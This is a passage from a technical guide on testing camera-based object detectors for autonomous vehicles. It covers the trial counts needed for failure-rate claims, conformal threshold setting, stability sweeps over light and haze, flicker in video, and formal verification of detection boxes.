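The records should also state what kind of failure occurred. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) analyses logs that count failures without separating misses from false alarms. It finds that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to interpret them conservatively.

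### Fifty cells at once

The 5% chance of error applies to one cell. If a developer runs 3,000 trials in each of 50 cells, and the detector is just over the limit in all of them, 2.5 cells will pass on average. The chance that at least one passes is 92%.

The usual remedy, which Schweighofer and colleagues describe, is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted chance of error by the number of tests. The $\delta$ for each of the 50 cells is then 0.001. Since $\ln 1{,}000$ is 6.9, each cell needs about 6,900 failure-free trials, and all 50 need about 345,000. The pedestrian grid with 405 cells would need about 3.6 million.

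The correction isn't necessary if the developer commits to withdrawing the whole claim when any cell fails. In that case, 3,000 trials per cell are enough, because a domain with even one bad cell has at most a 5% chance of passing. But most developers will want to keep the cells that pass and exclude the others from the operational design domain. Every cell is then a separate opportunity to accept an unsafe cell, so the developer must apply the correction.

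### Frames, recordings and foggy mornings

All of these sums assume independent trials, and consecutive video frames are nothing like independent. If the detector misses a pedestrian against a dark hedge in one frame, it will probably miss them in the next one too. A standard formula from survey statistics gives a rough equivalent number of independent trials for $m$ frames from one recording:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

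$\rho$ is the correlation between failures within the recording, from 0 for independent frames to 1 for frames that all succeed or fail together. Ten thousand frames from one foggy morning are worth about 10 trials if $\rho$ is 0.1, and about 2 if it is 0.5. The developer can't estimate $\rho$ from that morning alone, because the estimate depends on how much the failure rate varies between mornings.

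The safest approach is to treat a whole recording as one trial. S2R-Bench, the Beijing dataset, has 1,604 foggy frames from roughly 24 recordings. If the frames were independent trials, a perfect result would support the claim that the detector fails on fewer than 0.2% of frames. The same result would support only a weaker claim if each recording is one trial, namely that the detector fails somewhere in fewer than 12% of recordings. Even that figure is optimistic if several recordings come from the same day.

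Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, used a detector for lidar, a laser scanner. They wanted to show that no more than a given share of the boxes the detector kept were wrong. When they counted each recorded sequence as one independent unit, neither KITTI nor nuScenes had enough units to show that any target limit was met.

### Used test sets and missing weather

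A test set also loses value each time a developer uses it to choose between networks. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions on the same 3,000 trials and deploys one that had no failures. To keep the overall chance of wrongly accepting a network at 5%, the developer has to divide that 5% by 20, which allows each version a 0.25% chance. Each version then needs about 6,000 failure-free trials.

That correction only works if the developer decided on the 20 versions in advance. If they change the training after looking at the missed pedestrians, nobody can say how many networks to count, and EASA warns that they may need a new test set. It makes sense to keep several sealed test sets and use a new one for each release.

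No amount of data from one kind of weather gives a bound for another. The guarantee reported by Göring and colleagues is no exception. They say it "extends to distribution shift" because it also works on ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs on which classifiers do worse. But they calculated it using labelled images from ImageNet-V2, so it is an ordinary test in the new conditions rather than a prediction from the old ones.

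The margin is 5.5 percentage points on ImageNet-V2 and 2.2 on the original ImageNet validation set. Most of the difference comes from sample size, since a fifth of ImageNet-V2 is about 2,000 images and a fifth of the original set is 10,000, although the paper attributes it to the harder setting.

### Weighting the cells or passing every cell

Requiring 345,000 trials may seem excessive when some cells hardly ever occur. The alternative is to claim only an overall failure rate, in which each cell counts in proportion to how often the vehicle meets it:

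$$p_{\text{overall}} = \sum_c w_c\,p_c$$

Here $w_c$ is the share of encounters that fall in cell $c$, and $p_c$ is the failure rate there. If the developer draws trials at random from real operation, each cell is sampled in proportion to its weight, so 3,000 failure-free trials support an overall failure rate under 1 in 1,000.

Few developers have such a sample. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) notes that existing test cases often follow a different distribution from the domain, and proposes building a probability model of the domain and drawing test cases from it. Estimating the rate also takes more cases than showing that it is below a limit. By the paper's formula, estimating a rate near 1 in 1,000 to within half its value takes about 15,000 cases at 95% confidence.

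Even a random sample can miss a dangerous cell. If the detector always fails in a cell that accounts for 1 encounter in 1,000, there is a 5% chance that 3,000 trials won't include that cell. How often each cell occurs also depends on where the system is used. A fleet that moves from Madrid to Hamburg meets different weather, so an overall rate from Madrid no longer applies, but separate rates for each cell can be recombined using how often those cells occur in Hamburg.

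If every cell must meet the same strict limit, the developer will spend most of the test budget on conditions that cause little of the total risk. A reasonable compromise is a strict limit on the overall failure rate and a looser one on each cell. If no cell may exceed 1 failure in 100 trials, each of 50 cells needs about 690 failure-free trials with the Bonferroni correction, or about 34,000 in all. In the safety analysis, the developer must then judge whether a 1% failure rate is tolerable in a rare cell, which depends on what happens after a failure.

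### Setting the threshold with conformal risk control

So far, the confidence threshold has been fixed before the test. With conformal risk control, the developer instead states how many misses are acceptable and uses labelled images to find a threshold that meets this limit. The method works with any detector and needs no retraining.

1. Choose a miss budget $\alpha$, for example 0.2.
2. Collect $n$ labelled images from the intended conditions that played no part in training. These are the calibration images.
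3. Run the detector and keep even the boxes with very low scores.
4. For each possible threshold $\tau$, work out the share of real objects in each image that have no correct box scoring at least $\tau$. Average these shares over the images to get $\hat{R}(\tau)$.
5. Choose the highest threshold that satisfies the condition

$$\hat{\tau} = \max\left\{\tau : \frac{n}{n+1}\hat{R}(\tau) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha\right\}$$

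The term $1/(n+1)$ comes from assuming that the detector misses everything in the next, unseen image. With 200 calibration images and a budget of 0.2, the measured average can be at most 0.196. With a budget of 0.001, the developer needs at least 999 images, and with exactly 999 the detector must not miss anything.

The method guarantees that the expected share of missed objects in a new image is at most $\alpha$ if the new image and the calibration images are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the images is equally likely. A foggy image is not exchangeable with a set of clear calibration images. Exchangeability also fails within a single condition such as fog, because fog lasts for a while and the next frame resembles the last one more than it resembles a random calibration image.

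The guarantee has two other weaknesses. First, it holds on average over possible calibration sets, so with the threshold from a particular set, the detector may miss more than the limit allows. Patel and Jung used Learn then Test, a stricter related method that keeps the expected error within the limit with a stated probability, such as 95%. Second, the average gives each image the same weight. If the detector finds the only pedestrian in one image and misses all nine in another, the average share missed per image is 50%, but the detector has missed 90% of the pedestrians.

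### What the guarantee costs at night

In November 2026, Taylor and colleagues used this method to set their clear-day threshold for YOLOv8x, a large one-stage detector. With that threshold, the detector missed 28 to 36% of objects at night, above the 20% limit. Meeting the limit at night produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, too many for a car to brake for each one and still drive.

The method did much better on DAWN's web photographs, where a separate threshold for each type of weather kept misses within the budget with at most 6.2 false alarms per image. Taylor and colleagues split these images in half 200 times, using one half to set the thresholds and the other to test them. The single threshold for all weather missed 25.1% of objects in fog, and it exceeded the budget in fog in 98% of the splits.

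A 20% miss budget is far too high for a pedestrian detector, but this detector can't get much lower. Even with the threshold at 0.001, it missed 11 to 18% of the objects, so no threshold can meet a budget below that share.

Separate thresholds also require the car to identify the weather. The researchers tried to estimate the weather from the camera images, but their estimators couldn't reliably detect fog. If the car uses the clear-weather threshold in fog, the guarantee no longer applies.

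Taylor and colleagues propose a rule that doesn't require information about the weather. The developer decides how many false alarms, $\lambda$, they would accept to avoid one miss, and a second model estimates the probability that each box contains a real object. The system keeps the box if this probability is at least $1/(1+\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 10$, it keeps boxes that are estimated to be at least 9% likely to be real. The rule doesn't yet come with a limit on misses, and the second model's probabilities were too low in DAWN's fog, where 17% of the boxes rated close to 9% were real.

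Before reusing a threshold in new weather, a developer can test whether it still meets its limit there. In Patel and Jung's test, the data can show that the limit is met, show that it isn't, or be inconclusive. When frames were treated as the independent units, some thresholds clearly exceeded the limit after a move from clear weather to rain or from near objects to distant ones. The thresholds that still met it rejected most of the correct boxes. An assessor should therefore ask for the share of real objects the detector still finds and the number of independent recordings behind the result.

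## Why a small change of input can flip the output, and how to test for it

A detector can meet its miss limit in every condition cell and still stop detecting a pedestrian when the light changes by 2%, so stability needs its own tests. The design of these tests depends on what causes the sudden changes in the detector's output.

### Smooth scores and abrupt decisions

A network's layers multiply, add and apply simple continuous functions, so a tiny change to the image produces only a small change in each raw score. The software then turns those scores into yes-or-no decisions, so the final list of boxes can change abruptly.

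- At the confidence threshold, a box that scores 0.501 stays and a box that scores 0.499 disappears.
- At the choice of class, a van that scores 0.51 as a car and 0.49 as a truck changes class if each score moves by just over 0.01.
- At the removal of duplicate boxes, the overlap decides. Suppose two people stand side by side, their boxes are the same height and 40 pixels wide, and the overlap limit is 0.5. If the boxes lie 13.4 pixels apart, their IoU is 0.498 and both stay. At 13.2 pixels it is 0.504, and the routine deletes the lower-scoring box, even if that score is 0.9.

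Two-stage detectors also discard most of their proposed regions partway through, so even their scores can jump.

The margin $m$ is the distance between a score and the value at which the decision changes. How far the image can change before the score uses up this margin depends on the Lipschitz constant $L$, the smallest number for which

$$|s(x') - s(x)| \le L\,\|x' - x\|$$

holds for every pair of images $x$ and $x'$ in the range under study. Here $s$ is the score, so $L$ is the steepest slope that the score can have. No change smaller than the safe radius can flip the decision:

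$$r = \frac{m}{L}$$

Suppose a pedestrian scores 0.54, the threshold is 0.50, and the score changes by at most 2 per unit of brightness gain (the factor that multiplies every pixel). Dividing the margin of 0.04 by 2 gives a safe radius of 0.02, so no brightness change below 2% can remove the box. If the score does fall at the maximum rate, the box disappears at 2%. A pedestrian who scores 0.90 has a safe radius of 20%. For the van, both class scores can change, so the radius is only 0.02 / (2 + 2), or 0.5%.

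Finding $L$ is the hard part. An upper limit is easy to calculate by multiplying together the most that each layer can amplify a change. If each of 20 layers can at most double it, the limit is about one million, and a margin of 0.04 gives a safe radius of 0.00000004. The smallest brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image is 1/255, or about 0.004, so this guarantee is correct but useless. Measuring the slope at a few images can underestimate $L$, because the score may be steeper elsewhere, and only a proof can rule that out.

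### Worst-case patterns and real weather

The effect of a small input change depends heavily on the pattern of the change. For tiny changes, a network behaves roughly like a weighted sum of the pixel values. Suppose an image has a million pixels, half with a weight of +0.001 and half with −0.001, and each pixel changes by 1/255. Brightening every pixel leaves the sum unchanged because the contributions cancel, but brightening the pixels with positive weights and darkening the rest raises it by about 3.9.

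If the sign of every change matches the sign of the pixel's weight, all the contributions add up:

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.001 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 3.9$$

If the signs are random, most contributions cancel, and the typical total grows only with the square root of the number of pixels:

$$\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000} \times 0.001 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 0.004$$

Suppose this sum is the unbounded score $z$ that the network converts into a confidence of 0.82. Adding the aligned pattern with its signs reversed lowers the confidence to 0.08, while adding the random pattern leaves it at 0.82, although a person would notice neither change.

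A uniform change in brightness changes the score by the size of the change times the sum of the weights. With equal numbers of positive and negative weights, that sum is zero and the score stays the same. If 51% of the weights are positive, the sum is 20, and darkening every pixel by 1/255 lowers the score by about 0.08. To lower it by 3.9, every pixel would have to darken by 50/255.

Attackers calculate aligned patterns from the network's weights, and researchers call the resulting images adversarial examples. Clouds and fog also change the image, but their effects don't depend on the weights. A network may therefore fail against a one-step adversarial pattern yet withstand every realistic change in light, or it may resist all one-step patterns but fail when dusk darkens the image by 50 steps. The developer needs attack tests for the security analysis and tests with natural changes for the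 operating domain, and an assessor shouldn't accept one as a substitute for the other.

Searching for the worst case is still useful within a family of natural changes. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, moved the visible part of a photograph by one pixel, much as a slight turn of the camera would. The class predicted by DINOv2 changed in 2.4% of random one-pixel shifts, and for 6.6% of images when they chose the worst such shift for each image. A moving vehicle goes through many of these shifts every second, so the worst one matters more than the average suggests.

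### Aliasing

A small shift of the image can change a convolutional network's output, even though the network applies the same weights at every position. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, trace this to downsampling, where a layer keeps only some positions, for example every second one, to save computation.

Suppose a feature responds to a pedestrian's head with the row 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0. Keeping the first, third and fifth values gives 0, 1, 0. If the head moves one pixel to the right, the row becomes 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, and the same positions give 0, 0, 0, so the response is lost. This is called aliasing, and it happens because the samples are too far apart to capture such fine detail.

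Azulay and Weiss tested six image classifiers on 1,000 photographs. When they shrank a photograph, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel, the predicted class changed up to 30% of the time. With an ordinary crop of the photograph, it changed 5 to 14% of the time for five of the six networks. One of the networks reduces the image by an overall factor of 60 in each direction, so only about 1 in 3,600 shifts lines up exactly with its sampling grid. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) reports the same pattern in a more recent experiment, where accuracy peaked when the shift matched the sampling interval.

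*Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) addresses this by blurring the features slightly before downsampling. If the layer first replaces each value with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour, the two rows above become (0, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0.25, 0.25). Both add up to 0.5, so later layers still receive the signal.

In *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection*, Manfredi and Wang (2020) tested whether the problem affects detectors. They made four versions of each COCO image, at most one pixel apart, and calculated the average precision from the most favourable version of every image and then from the least favourable. At an overlap threshold of 0.5, the difference was 5.1 points for RetinaNet, 6.4 for Faster R-CNN and 8.1 for CenterNet. In one example, the predicted label for the same animal changed from elephant to cow. Blurring before downsampling reduced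 the difference to 3.4 points for RetinaNet and 4.6 for Faster R-CNN.

Newer designs do better, at least in classification. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) raised the share of images that kept their predicted class after a random half-pixel shift from 82.0% to 98.7%, with no loss of accuracy. Those shifts were cyclic, so pixels leaving one side of the image re-entered on the other. When a real camera moves, new scenery enters the view instead, and Shifman and Weiss found that networks built to withstand cyclic shifts still fail on some realistic ones.

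### Automatic exposure and flashing lights

The camera can also turn a change in the scene into a much larger change in the image. Yan, Bryson and Dansereau (2025), in *JOCA*, model a camera in which each image determines the exposure time and gain for the next. When a car leaves a tunnel, the camera therefore takes its first outdoor image with the tunnel settings. If the light is 20 times stronger outside, a coat with a pixel value of 80 in the tunnel should have a value of 1,600 outside, but pixel values stop at 255. Every surface that would have had a value of 13 or more in the tunnel is also recorded as 255.

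*Bracketing Shows the Way* (2026) examined a tunnel exit at an emulated speed of 32 m/s, about 115 km/h. The automatically exposed images became almost entirely overexposed, and a program that used them to track the vehicle's position failed. A detector can't find a pedestrian in a completely white part of an image either, though the study didn't test one. Taking several exposures in quick succession preserved enough detail for the program to keep tracking.

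A developer can't reproduce this failure by brightening a stored tunnel image, because that image doesn't show the overexposed road outside. The test has to include the camera and its exposure control, on a real drive or in a simulator that models both.

Flashing lights can repeatedly lower a detector's confidence in the same object. For *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) used the front camera of a Tesla Model 3 to film a car with emergency lights on its roof, for 15 seconds with the lights off and 15 seconds with them on. They ran the video through publicly available detectors trained on COCO. With the lights off, the detectors' confidence scores for the car stayed above 0.9. With the lights on, the scores from YOLOv9, Faster R-CNN and SSD (an older one-stage detector) repeatedly fell below 0.4. SSD's score was 0.98 in one frame with the lights off and 0.03 in one with them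 on.

In a recording from another camera, the scores rose and fell about 1.3 times a second, the same rate that a light sensor measured at the lamps, so the lamps are the likely cause. With a blue set of lamps, Faster R-CNN scored the car above 0.9 in 90% of frames, but with a red and blue set, 20% of its scores were below 0.4. The scores were least stable in the dark. Feldman and colleagues had no access to Tesla's detector, so their results can't explain the accidents in which Teslas hit parked emergency vehicles. But the results do show that a stability test under steady lamplight would miss the important case of flashing lamps.

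### Running a sweep

In a sweep, the developer changes one property of an image in small steps and records what happens to each object. Four properties cover much of what light and weather do to an image.

| Property | Alteration of a pixel value $x$ | Meaning of the setting |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | $x' = g\,x$ | $g$ is the gain |
| Contrast | $x' = \mu + c\,(x-\mu)$ | $\mu$ is the image's mean value; $c$ below 1 lowers contrast |
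| Blur | Weighted average of the surrounding pixels | The width of the average in pixels |
| Haze | $x' = t\,x + (1-t)\,A$ | $t$ is the transmission and $A$ the airlight |

The developer should undo the camera's tone curve before altering brightness or haze. A convincing test across a range of haze levels also requires the distance to each object.

The procedure is as follows:

1. Measure how much each property varies in recordings from the condition cell, both from one frame to the next and over a few seconds. If consecutive frames at dusk differ in brightness by less than 6% in 99.9% of cases, 6% is a defensible size for the frame-to-frame test.
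2. Decide before the test what counts as a flip: a box that appears or disappears, a change of class, or a box that moves by more than a stated amount.
3. Sweep each property over its measured range, using the complete detector with its deployed threshold and duplicate removal. Record each object's score as well as the final boxes.
4. Search combinations of properties for the lowest margin.
5. Check the results against real video from the same cell.

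Taking the size of a test change from another dataset can mislead, because the same kind of change can do more harm on some images than on others. *YOLO Object Detectors for Robotics* (2026) found that brightness changes were among the most damaging alterations on its own images of tools but among the mildest on COCO. Matching two conditions on a single image statistic, such as contrast, isn't enough either. *AegisBench* (2026), a benchmark for finding people from the air after disasters, compared simulated smoke and dust with nearly identical contrast, and dust caused more missed detections than smoke in all 18 comparisons.

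The steps have to be small enough that the test doesn't miss a flip between them. If the slope never exceeds 2 and the steps are 0.5% of gain, every setting is within 0.25% of a tested one, so the score can't fall more than 0.005 below the nearest tested value. An object that scores at least 0.505 at every tested setting then can't drop below a threshold of 0.50 between them. Since the true maximum slope is usually unknown, the developer should also halve the steps on a sample of images and check for new flips.

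Testing combinations of settings quickly requires a lot of computation. With 21 settings for each of the four properties, one image has 194,481 versions. A search can instead start with the objects that have the smallest margins and repeatedly move to whichever neighbouring setting lowers the score most. A flip found this way is a real counterexample, but failing to find one does not prove that none exists, because the search may have stopped at a local minimum.

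### Tests without labels

A sweep is a form of metamorphic testing, which checks a rule about how two outputs should relate instead of checking each against a correct answer. For example, a 3% change in brightness shouldn't add or remove a box. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) describes how DeepTest applied such rules to driving networks, using changes in light and weather. Later tools used generative networks to make the weather look more realistic.

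The rule needs a tolerance and has to hold for the change being tested. *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) changes the weather to snow while keeping the lane's direction the same, and limits how much the planned path and the detections may differ. But if the snow completely hides something, such as a distant pedestrian, the detector's output should change, and the test wrongly reports a fault.

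*TigAug* (2025) tests traffic-light detectors with altered weather and camera effects, and uses mAP to judge whether the outputs agree. mAP tolerates small movements of the boxes, but it can't show whether a particular traffic light disappeared at the threshold used in deployment, so a safety test should match the boxes one by one.

### The flip rate and what it hides

The flip rate is the share of adjacent steps at which an object's status changes:

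$$F = \frac{c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_m}{m\,(n-1)}$$

Here $m$ is the number of objects, $n$ is the number of settings or video frames, and $c_i$ is the number of times that object $i$ gains or loses its correct box from one step to the next. The formula follows the "flip probability" for image classifiers in *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023).

Published flip rates often measure different things. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019), the "flip rate" is a network's flip probability divided by that of AlexNet, an early network, so a value of 0.5 means half as many flips as AlexNet. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a study of traffic-sign recognition at night, counts label changes only on signs tracked for at least five frames. This leaves out signs that the detector finds only briefly, which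 may be the least stable.

Even with an agreed formula, an average can hide dangerous cases. Suppose a developer follows 100 pedestrians through 51 haze settings, which gives 5,000 adjacent pairs, and counts 50 flips. The 1% flip rate could mean that the network stopped detecting 50 pedestrians, once each, as the haze thickened, as expected near the limit of visibility. It could also mean that one pedestrian switched between detected and missed at every step. Averaging the changes in score has the same problem. If 99 scores move by 0.001 and one falls by 0.6, the mean change is only 0.007.

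Performance curves look smooth because they combine thousands of detections that each disappear suddenly, but at different severities. In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026), the mAP of four detectors on COCO declined steadily as the image alterations became more severe. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) reports that mAP varied much more across fog levels for YOLO11 networks trained only on clean images than for those also trained on foggy images. This is evidence that training on foggy images reduces sensitivity to fog, but it can't show how often a network loses and regains an individual drone.

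Averaging over types of alteration hides even more. In *AegisBench*, YOLOv11 found 89.1% of people in clean images, 85.5% with streaks of rain and none in low light. Glare on water raised Faster R-CNN's false alarms from 33 to 655. The report on a sweep should therefore give flips and false alarms separately for each alteration, along with the largest drop in score and the objects with the smallest margins.

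### Flicker in video

Video tests include changes that nobody thought to simulate. *Beyond Benchmarks* compared results on still images and on the night-time videos they came from. YOLO-TS, a network designed for traffic signs, scored 90.8 mAP50 on the stills and 70.5 on the videos. The people who selected the stills had discarded frames with severe glare or motion blur, where a detector is likely to fail.

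An object can be detected in both of two adjacent frames, in only one or in neither. *OMR* (2024) classifies lane markings this way, as stable, flickering or missing. Treating missing objects as a separate case prevents a detector that never finds a pedestrian from looking perfectly stable. Boxes that move with a walking pedestrian shouldn't count as flicker, so the developer has to match objects between frames before comparing them.

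The length of a gap in detection matters as much as the number of flips. Ten isolated missed frames may do no harm, while ten in a row at 30 frames per second leave the car without a detection for a third of a second. *Following the Flow* (2026) reports the longest run of missed detections as a share of the time the object is present. For a vehicle, it would be more useful to report that run in seconds or metres travelled, which can be compared with the stopping distance.

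Tracking software can bridge short gaps in detection by retaining an object from earlier frames. *Albireo* (2026) keeps a confirmed object through at most two consecutive misses if its last detection scored at least 0.5. Without such a rule, the tracker may delete the object after one miss and then require several new detections before reporting it again, which lengthens the gap.

Flashing lights can cause detection gaps longer than a two-frame allowance. In a 24-frame-per-second video, one cycle at 1.3 flashes a second lasts about 18 frames, so a detection score that stays low for a quarter of the cycle causes a gap of four or five frames. Feldman and colleagues tried three common trackers on such a video, and none compensated for the lost detections. The developer should measure flicker before and after tracking, so that the tracker doesn't hide an unstable detector.

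Vassilev and colleagues set a stricter requirement for their stop-sign tests. Once confidence has passed the threshold, it must stay above it as the car approaches. In their real drive at 10 mph, the average confidence of the five detectors was above 0.75 from about 28 m to 12 m. It then fell from 0.85 to 0.15 at about 10 m and recovered at 7 m, just before the 6 m stopping distance. A person was partly hiding the sign, so the view may have changed considerably, but braking software that acted on each frame separately could have released the brakes.

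### Stability of the learning algorithm

Even if a trained detector is stable, training it again may produce one that behaves differently. The first detector's bounding boxes may stay steady under every change of light, while the next version, trained on almost the same data, misses far more people in fog. EASA has separate objectives for the stability of the training process (LM-11) and of the trained network (LM-12).

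To test this, the developer retrains the network several times, changing only the random seed, and compares the results cell by cell. The overall figures are of little use because networks with equal average scores can still differ in unusual conditions, a problem called underspecification. Suppose three retrained networks miss 4.3%, 4.7% and 4.4% of 10,000 pedestrians. In the cell for rain at night, which contains 200 of those pedestrians, they might miss 40, 70 and 54, or 20%, 35% and 27%. Since all three were tested on the same images, the developer can also count how many pedestrians one network found and another missed.

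*Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) uses a similar design for drone detection, reporting the mean and standard deviation over three training runs for clear air and each of ten fog levels. Three runs can reveal a large problem but can't rule one out. If the results follow a normal distribution, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation is about six times the measured value with three runs, and about 1.8 times with ten.

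The developer should then alter the training data slightly, for example by leaving out one recording day at a time. If leaving out one morning raises the miss rate in fog from 12% to 25%, the detector's performance in fog depends heavily on that morning. Part of the rise may be chance, because removing images also changes the order in which training uses the rest. The developer should therefore compare the rise with the spread between random seeds. A rise well outside that spread is a reason to record more foggy mornings.

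## Proving stability over a range of light or haze

A sweep with 21 brightness settings leaves 20 gaps between them, and a box could disappear in any of those gaps. Formal verification covers the gaps too, by proving that a property holds for every setting in an interval:

$$f\big(T_\theta(x_0)\big)\ \text{stays within tolerance for every}\ \theta\in[\theta_{\min},\theta_{\max}]$$

Here $x_0$ is one particular image, $T_\theta$ alters it with strength $\theta$, and $f$ is the detector. A complete claim might be that, for this image and every brightness shift between −0.05 and +0.05, the detector returns a pedestrian box that scores at least 0.5 and has an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true box. Pixel values run from 0 to 1 here, so 0.05 is about 13 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

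A verifier is a program that searches for such proofs. It either finds a proof, finds a counterexample (a setting at which the property fails), or runs out of time. If it runs out of time, the detector may or may not be stable over the whole interval.

### Intervals on a two-pixel image

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, replaces each value passing through the network with a range, computed layer by layer. For example, an image might have two pixels, $x_1 = 0.6$ and $x_2 = 0.4$, and the network's score might be $x_1 - x_2$, or 0.2. If each pixel can change separately by up to 0.1, $x_1$ lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and $x_2$ between 0.3 and 0.5. The score then lies between 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.0 and 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If the detection threshold is 0.1, this range doesn't prove that the detection survives.

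But dusk darkens neighbouring pixels together. If both shift by the same amount $b$, the score is $(0.6+b)-(0.4+b)$, which is always 0.2.

The developer can give the verifier this information by adding a layer in front of the network that takes only $b$ as input and outputs the altered image. The verifier then has to cover one number instead of 2.8 million. The same method works for haze. For objects at a single distance, the Koschmieder law turns a pixel $x$ into $A + t(x-A)$. With an airlight $A$ of 0.8 and a transmission $t$ between 0.9 and 1, the score in the example is $0.2t$, which stays between 0.18 and 0.20. Separate ranges for the two pixels would give 0.16 to 0.22.

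The extra layer doesn't help if the verifier uses plain intervals. After that layer, the verifier has only the ranges "0.5 to 0.7" and "0.3 to 0.5", with no record that both come from the same $b$, so the score again comes out between 0.0 and 0.4. To keep that link, the verifier has to carry formulas in $b$ through the network.

Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, make a similar argument about camera movement. Pixel ranges wide enough to include a slightly turned view of a traffic sign also include a huge number of images that aren't views of it, and the resulting bounds are too loose to prove anything. They therefore describe the view by the camera's angles and position. As the camera turns, a pixel's value follows a curve. They sample the curve at several angles, use its steepest slope to bound the values between samples,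 and enclose it in straight lines that a verifier can process. Their bounds were up to 7% tighter than those of an earlier method, with a speed-up of up to 89%. The method needs mostly flat scenes, such as signs and road markings.

Haze over objects at different distances needs similar treatment, because the transmission $e^{-\beta d}$ is a curve in $\beta$, not a straight line.

### Linear bounds and splitting

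Many networks contain ReLU steps, which replace negative numbers with zero. This puts a kink in the formulas. Suppose a brightness shift $b$ between −0.1 and 0.1 enters a ReLU step, which returns $h = \max(0, b)$, and the score is

$$s = 0.03 + 2h - b$$

The detection survives if the score $s$ stays above zero. It does, because its lowest value is 0.03, at $b = 0$. Plain intervals can't prove this because they combine the lowest $h$ (0) with the highest $b$ (0.1) and give a lower bound of −0.07, although $h$ and $b$ never take those values together.

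A linear relaxation replaces the kink with straight lines above and below it. Any line $\alpha b$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 lies on or below $h$, so

$$s \ge 0.03 + (2\alpha - 1)\,b$$

With $\alpha = 0$ or $\alpha = 1$, the lower bound is still −0.07. With $\alpha = 0.5$, $b$ cancels out and the bound rises to 0.03, which completes the proof. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, that tunes such lines automatically throughout the network on a graphics processor.

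If no choice of lines is good enough, the verifier splits the problem into cases, a method called branch-and-bound. For $b$ below zero, $h$ is 0 and the score is $0.03 - b$. For $b$ above zero, $h$ equals $b$ and the score is $0.03 + b$. Neither case contains a kink, and both scores are at least 0.03.

In a deep network, each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative can double the number of cases, so 30 of them can produce over a billion. The verifier avoids most of this work because it stops splitting a case as soon as its bounds prove the property. When the only input is a brightness shift, it can also cut the interval into 100 short pieces and prove the property on each one. This would be infeasible with a separate range for every pixel, since halving each of 2.8 million ranges gives $2^{2{,}800{,}000}$ pieces.

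### Box overlap and duplicate removal

For a detector, the verifier also has to bound the overlap between boxes. Suppose a true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, the detector's box matches it exactly, and the verifier has proved that no edge moves by more than 2 pixels. Plain interval arithmetic combines the smallest possible intersection, 36 × 96 = 3,456 pixels, with the largest possible box, 44 × 104 = 4,576 pixels:

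$$\text{IoU} \ge \frac{3{,}456}{4{,}000 + 4{,}576 - 3{,}456} = 0.675$$

No single box can be that small and that large at once. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024) show in *Verification for Object Detection* that the lowest IoU always occurs with each edge at one end of its range, so checking 16 combinations is enough. Here the true minimum is 0.864. If the overlap limit is 0.7, only the exact calculation gives a proof.

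Duplicate removal is harder to handle. Suppose the correct box scores between 0.60 and 0.70 over the interval, and a badly placed box that overlaps it scores between 0.55 and 0.65. Because the score ranges cross, the verifier can't rule out a setting at which duplicate removal keeps the bad box and deletes the good one. *Safety-Aware Hardening of 3D Object Detection Neural Network Systems* (2020) identifies this problem for boxes that provably contain the whole object, and replaces the usual routine with one that preserves that guarantee. Detectors without duplicate removal, such as YOLO26, avoid the problem.

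### Proofs for a small runway detector

Cohen and colleagues, from Airbus and the French research centre ONERA, applied their method to a network that finds a single runway. The network takes colour images of 256 by 256 pixels and has three convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. The layer sizes imply about 17 million weights. The test used 40 synthetic images of approaches to Reykjavík in clear weather, at 0.33 to 1.08 nautical miles from the runway.

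The table gives the percentage of boxes proven to have an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true runway. Both result columns use CROWN, a method based on linear bounds, for the network itself.

| Change | Size | Exact overlap bounds | Plain interval overlap bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared brightness shift | 0.004 | 94.4 | 77.8 |
| | 0.006 | 86.1 | 38.9 |
| | 0.008 | 66.7 | 11.1 |
| Each pixel separately | 0.0004 | 97.2 | 25.0 |
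| | 0.0006 | 75.0 | 2.8 |
| | 0.0008 | 27.8 | 0.0 |
| Contrast | 0.01 | 82.5 | 69.1 |
| | 0.02 | 58.8 | 32.0 |
| | 0.03 | 38.1 | 13.4 |

The researchers couldn't prove any box stable with plain interval propagation through the network. The exact overlap calculation took negligible time compared with bounding the network.

The proofs covered brightness shifts about ten times as large when all pixels shifted together as when each pixel changed separately. Looser bounds for separate changes probably explain part of this difference. Networks may also be less stable under separate changes, since these include the worst-case patterns that an attacker would calculate.

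All these ranges are small. A shift of 0.006 is about one and a half steps out of 255. For a pixel with a value of 0.3, that is a 2% change in brightness. A test that allows 6% between frames would need a range three times as wide. The largest separate change in the table, 0.0008, is a fifth of one step.

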